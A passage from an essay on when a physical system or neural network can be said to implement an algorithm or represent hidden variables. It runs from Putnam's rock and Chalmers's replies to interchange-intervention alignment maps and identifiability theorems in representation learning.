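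The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. Suppose all we know about three things is that some relation connects the first to the second and the second to the third, and connects nothing else. Ann, her daughter and her granddaughter fit this description under the relation "is the mother of". So do a spoon, a shoe and the moon, because we can define a relation that holds from the spoon to the shoe, from the shoe to the moon, and nowhere else. If any relation will do, we learn little more from the structure than how many things there are.

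We can rule out trivial mappings by saying which relation we mean. If the relation is "mother of", for example, a set of spoons can't satisfy it. The ring in the fly's brain is informative because the claim is that neighbouring cells excite one another, not just that sixteen cells can be drawn in a circle. Experimenters could test that claim with a laser.

### Transitions that never happened

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied to Putnam that a mapping must also hold in situations that did not occur. A traffic light's rule covers what the light would do from any of its states and after any input. Suppose the light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button. For the rock to realise this light, something has to count as pressing the button, such as tapping the rock with a hammer. If someone had tapped the rock at minute 2, it would have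 had to move to a temperature labelled "amber", and without a tap it would have had to stay at one labelled "green". Rocks don't behave like this. If a cloud had covered the sun, the temperature might have been 14.1 degrees, which has no label.

Chalmers then showed that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps running whatever else happens, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state. Labelling every combination of clock reading and dial setting then gives a mapping that also holds for runs that never took place. For example, if someone had set the dial to "start at green", the next clock reading would have counted as amber. Adding a record of past inputs extends the method to automata that take inputs.

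Chalmers therefore added a requirement that each part of the abstract state map to a separate part of the physical system, and that the physical parts affect one another as the rule specifies. When the 6502 adds two bytes, for example, it holds each bit on its own wire, and each bit of the result depends on particular bits of the inputs. A clock and a dial can't imitate an adder under this requirement, because they have no separate part for each bit that responds to the right other bits.

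This convincingly answers the rock and wall examples, but it still allows more than one mapping. Consider a circuit whose output is high only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, it is an AND gate. If low stands for 1, the output is 1 whenever either input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both readings hold for every possible input, and both give each bit its own wire.

### Any algorithm, any network

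Trained networks often spread one piece of information over many units, so requiring each of an algorithm's variables to match a separate set of units might exclude the correct mapping. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that recombines a layer's activity into new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to each variable, carry out interchange interventions on those coordinates, and use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activity.

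Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
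- In every layer, there is some activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The network that adds x, y and z illustrates the proof, if we suppose it meets the conditions. Each input produces a different pattern in the layer, so the pattern identifies the input. A single real number can distinguish countably many inputs, so the map can encode the whole input in every coordinate. If the input is 4, 5, 8, we can therefore recover all three numbers from the coordinate assigned to x + y, then calculate that x + y is 9.

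Now we copy that coordinate into the run on 1, 2, 3. This gives a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, so we can still choose which activity it becomes when we reverse the map. We choose one that makes the network output 12 if our hypothesis is that it adds x and y first, or 14 if our hypothesis is that it adds y and z first. With a suitable φ for each, both hypotheses pass every test.

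A newer form of Putnam's trick covers interventions as well as recordings. Testing what would have happened doesn't rule it out, because we chose the map to give the right answers to those tests. Chalmers's requirement for separate parts would rule it out, but only by assuming that the network doesn't spread its variables across shared units.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether such maps can be found, Sutter and colleagues trained them on Pythia, a family of language models whose training records are public. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Copying in that variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should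 change the answer from Juana to Kristi.

With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100 per cent in untrained models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. But a random network can still preserve some information about the whole sentence, and the map is itself a neural network, which Sutter and colleagues trained on a million interventions. The map could therefore learn to do the task in place of the language model.

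### What training changes

Sutter and colleagues' own data provide a partial answer. They followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with only one or two layers became perfect later, and linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activity, came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. So training made the task's variable easier to extract.

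This suggests we should trust simple maps more than complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so even a linear map may add something the model lacks. Researchers who trained decoders had already argued about how complicated a decoder should be, and never settled it.

Another test, in which the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences, seems more convincing to me. Even a complex map failed on the untrained model, so it must have depended on the particular names it had seen. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. Ventris's sound values passed a similar test when they made sense of a tablet he hadn't used. But a map that works on new names could still be doing the computation itself, since it could learn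 a general rule such as "check which name comes up again".

We have good reason to prefer a simple mapping when the alternative is a list. The rock's mapping needs a new entry every minute, while a real traffic light's needs only three entries however long we watch. If we compare mappings by the number of bits it takes to write them down, the length of the rock's will eventually exceed the traffic light's by any number of bits we choose.

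However, the number of bits depends on the language we write in. Othello-GPT's code looked complicated in terms of "black" and "white" but simple in terms of "mine" and "yours". Changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a dictionary for translating one into the other. This can't offset a list that keeps growing, but it can easily change which of two short mappings is shorter. So simplicity is good at excluding Putnam's mappings but much worse at choosing between two sensible ones.

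*A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) approaches the problem through practical use, and looks for an algorithm to identify the automaton that a system "naturally" implements. The rock does badly by this standard too, because to use it as a traffic light, we would already need to know the right colour to write the next entry in the table.

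### Two sources and a rotation

Mathematicians have also studied when hidden variables can be recovered uniquely. Suppose two people are talking in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices, s₁ and s₂. We don't know the weights, and we assume only that the voices are independent, so knowing one doesn't help us predict the other.

If both sources follow the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their joint probability density is

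p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Now define two other signals:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

This is a rotation by 45° combined with a reflection. Since u² + v² = s₁² + s₂², the formula for u and v is the same as for s₁ and s₂. u and v are also independent, and they would explain the recordings equally well with different weights. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle, so we couldn't determine which pair is real even from an infinitely long recording.

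The ambiguity largely disappears when the sources are not Gaussian. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1. If both are +1, u is √2 and v is 0. If they differ, u is 0 and v is either √2 or −√2. Exactly one of u and v is always 0, so they are not independent, and a test of independence can distinguish them from the original pair. We still don't know which source to call the first, or which sign each should have. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this method, independent component analysis, works for linear mixtures as long as at most one source is Gaussian.

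If the mixing can be non-linear, hidden variables can't be recovered from observations alone without some additional structure. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs of this. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but we can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so they are independent of height. We could equally well keep weight and replace height with a percentile among people of the same weight. Each procedure gives two independent variables that fully explain the data, but neither pair has to be what caused people's heights and weights.

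### Buying back uniqueness

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, list several restrictions that researchers use to recover hidden variables. Some use extra labels, such as the time or place of each observation. Others compare data before and after an intervention, assume that few hidden variables affect one another, or limit the function that produces the data. A common standard of success is

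Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

Here Z_j is a recovered variable, Z* stands for the true variables, π reorders them, and ψ_j is a reversible change of scale. Recovering temperature in Fahrenheit when the system uses Celsius counts as success, but recovering a mixture of temperature and humidity does not.

Labels can help even with Gaussian sources. Suppose both voices have a variance of 1 by day, but the first has a variance of 4 at night, and the microphones stay where they are. By day u and v are independent, as before. At night their covariance is (4 − 1)/2, or 1.5, so they are dependent. Only the original voices are independent both by day and at night. This method requires the label "night" to come from outside the recordings and the variances of the two voices to change by different amounts.

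Interventions can separate variables that usually occur together. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder compares pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It can recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove several theorems about what a network learns when people train it to classify things. They assume that a weighted sum of the hidden variables z determines how likely each label is. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of these variables that affect the labels. If the layer has at least n′ units, every perfectly trained network has activity of the form

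h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a table of weights and ν is activity that has no effect on the output. In other words, the useful part of the activity is a linear mixture of the hidden variables. If there are fewer than n′ units, the best network generally has to distort them. In a simulation where n′ was 8, non-linear networks did better than linear ones with two, four or six units, and both did almost perfectly with eight or ten.

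Undoing the mixture requires stronger assumptions. One of Zhou and Klindt's theorems concerns a layer with exactly as many units as hidden variables. If activity can't be negative, its total variation within each class is fixed, and training minimizes energy use, each unit ends up representing a single variable, because mixing variables uses more energy. For example, suppose two independent, non-negative variables, z₁ and z₂, each have a mean and variance of 1. A unit with activity (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has a variance of 1, but its mean is about 1.41, so it uses more energy than a unit that follows z₁ alone.

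Another theorem relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the hidden variables are active at any time. Three variables can then share two units:

| Active variable | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z₂ = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z₃ = 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only one variable is ever active, activity of 2 in both units must mean that z₃ is 2. Without that assumption, z₁ and z₂ might both be 2 instead. If at most k variables are active at once, two different sets of values differ in at most 2k places. Zhou and Klindt require that multiplying such a difference by A never gives zero, so different sets of values always produce different activity. An investigator who doesn't know A has to estimate it from many examples, usually with dictionary learning.

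### The same answer every time

Even if a network learns the same representation each time it is trained from a different random starting point, that representation may not reflect what produced the data. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two properties that people often confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces it, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the hidden variables that produced the data.

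If all the ripe apples in the training pictures are red, a thousand networks trained to pick out ripe ones might all learn to detect redness instead. Their representations would then agree almost perfectly, even though none of them represented ripeness.

Nelson and colleagues express agreement between two training runs as

‖f − r∘f′‖ ≤ ε

where f and f′ are the functions that turn inputs into activity in the two networks, r is an allowed transformation such as a rotation, and ε is the largest difference that remains. They prove a result of this kind for the middle layers of many networks. It assumes that training always leads to the same outputs, and ε depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. Independent component analysis can then remove most of the remaining rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the variables undecided.

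None of this requires strong assumptions about the world. To show that the representation also matches the hidden variables, Nelson and colleagues need a similar limit on how much the process that produced the data stretches distances, and they need the network to reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Although researchers can measure how well two networks agree, they can't measure distances between hidden variables they haven't found yet.

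Correct outputs are not enough to establish even the first claim. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows that one can always add information to a representation without changing what the network does. For example, one could add a unit that records the background of a photograph and have the next layer ignore it. Zhou and Klindt's ν allows for such additions.

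### Restrictions we can defend

All these theorems guarantee a unique mapping by restricting either how the system can encode things or how the world produces its inputs. A specification would supply that restriction. For example, the 6502's designers could say that each bit has its own wire and that high stands for 1, which rules out the OR gate. If nobody designed the system, each restriction needs its own justification.

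Some of Zhou and Klindt's assumptions are reasonable for brains. A neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, and firing uses energy. But their theorem about single units also assumes that the number of neurons equals the number of hidden variables, and nobody can check that without already knowing what the variables are.

Sparsity is plausible for some variables but not for others. Only a few of the objects an animal knows are in front of it at any moment, so variables that stand for objects may be sparse. Heading and temperature are not sparse, because an animal always has a heading and the air always has a temperature. Finding that few neurons are active doesn't show that the variable they encode is sparse, because a few active neurons can encode a variable that is always present, as the bump in the fly's compass does.

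Independence is hard to defend, because many things that matter to an animal go together, like the colour and ripeness of fruit. Interventions need fewer assumptions about the world, but an experimenter who stimulates some neurons still has to assume that this changes only one variable. In the fly, anatomy made it possible to aim at the right cells, but a researcher who doesn't know which neurons carry a variable can't be sure of changing it alone.

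The restriction that seems easiest to defend is that the map use only differences that the consumer of the state responds to, and only operations that the consumer can carry out. A neuron can read a weighted sum, so we have a reason to look for one besides our taste for simple maps. Marom and colleagues' robot reads the order of spikes, so order is the right place to look in that case. The restriction rules out a map for the rock that groups 14.0 degrees with 14.9 and 14.2 with 15.1, because nothing in or around the rock responds to temperature in that way.

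Unlike a preference for simplicity, this restriction is a claim about the system that experimenters can check. To check it, they must find the consumer, which is difficult in a brain, where almost every area sends signals to many others. In an artificial network, the next layer begins with a weighted sum, but several layers together can extract information that no single layer can, so the result depends on how many layers we count as the consumer. The restriction also narrows down the format of a representation more than its content. The frog's tongue responds to the same state in the same way whether that state stands for a speck or for food.
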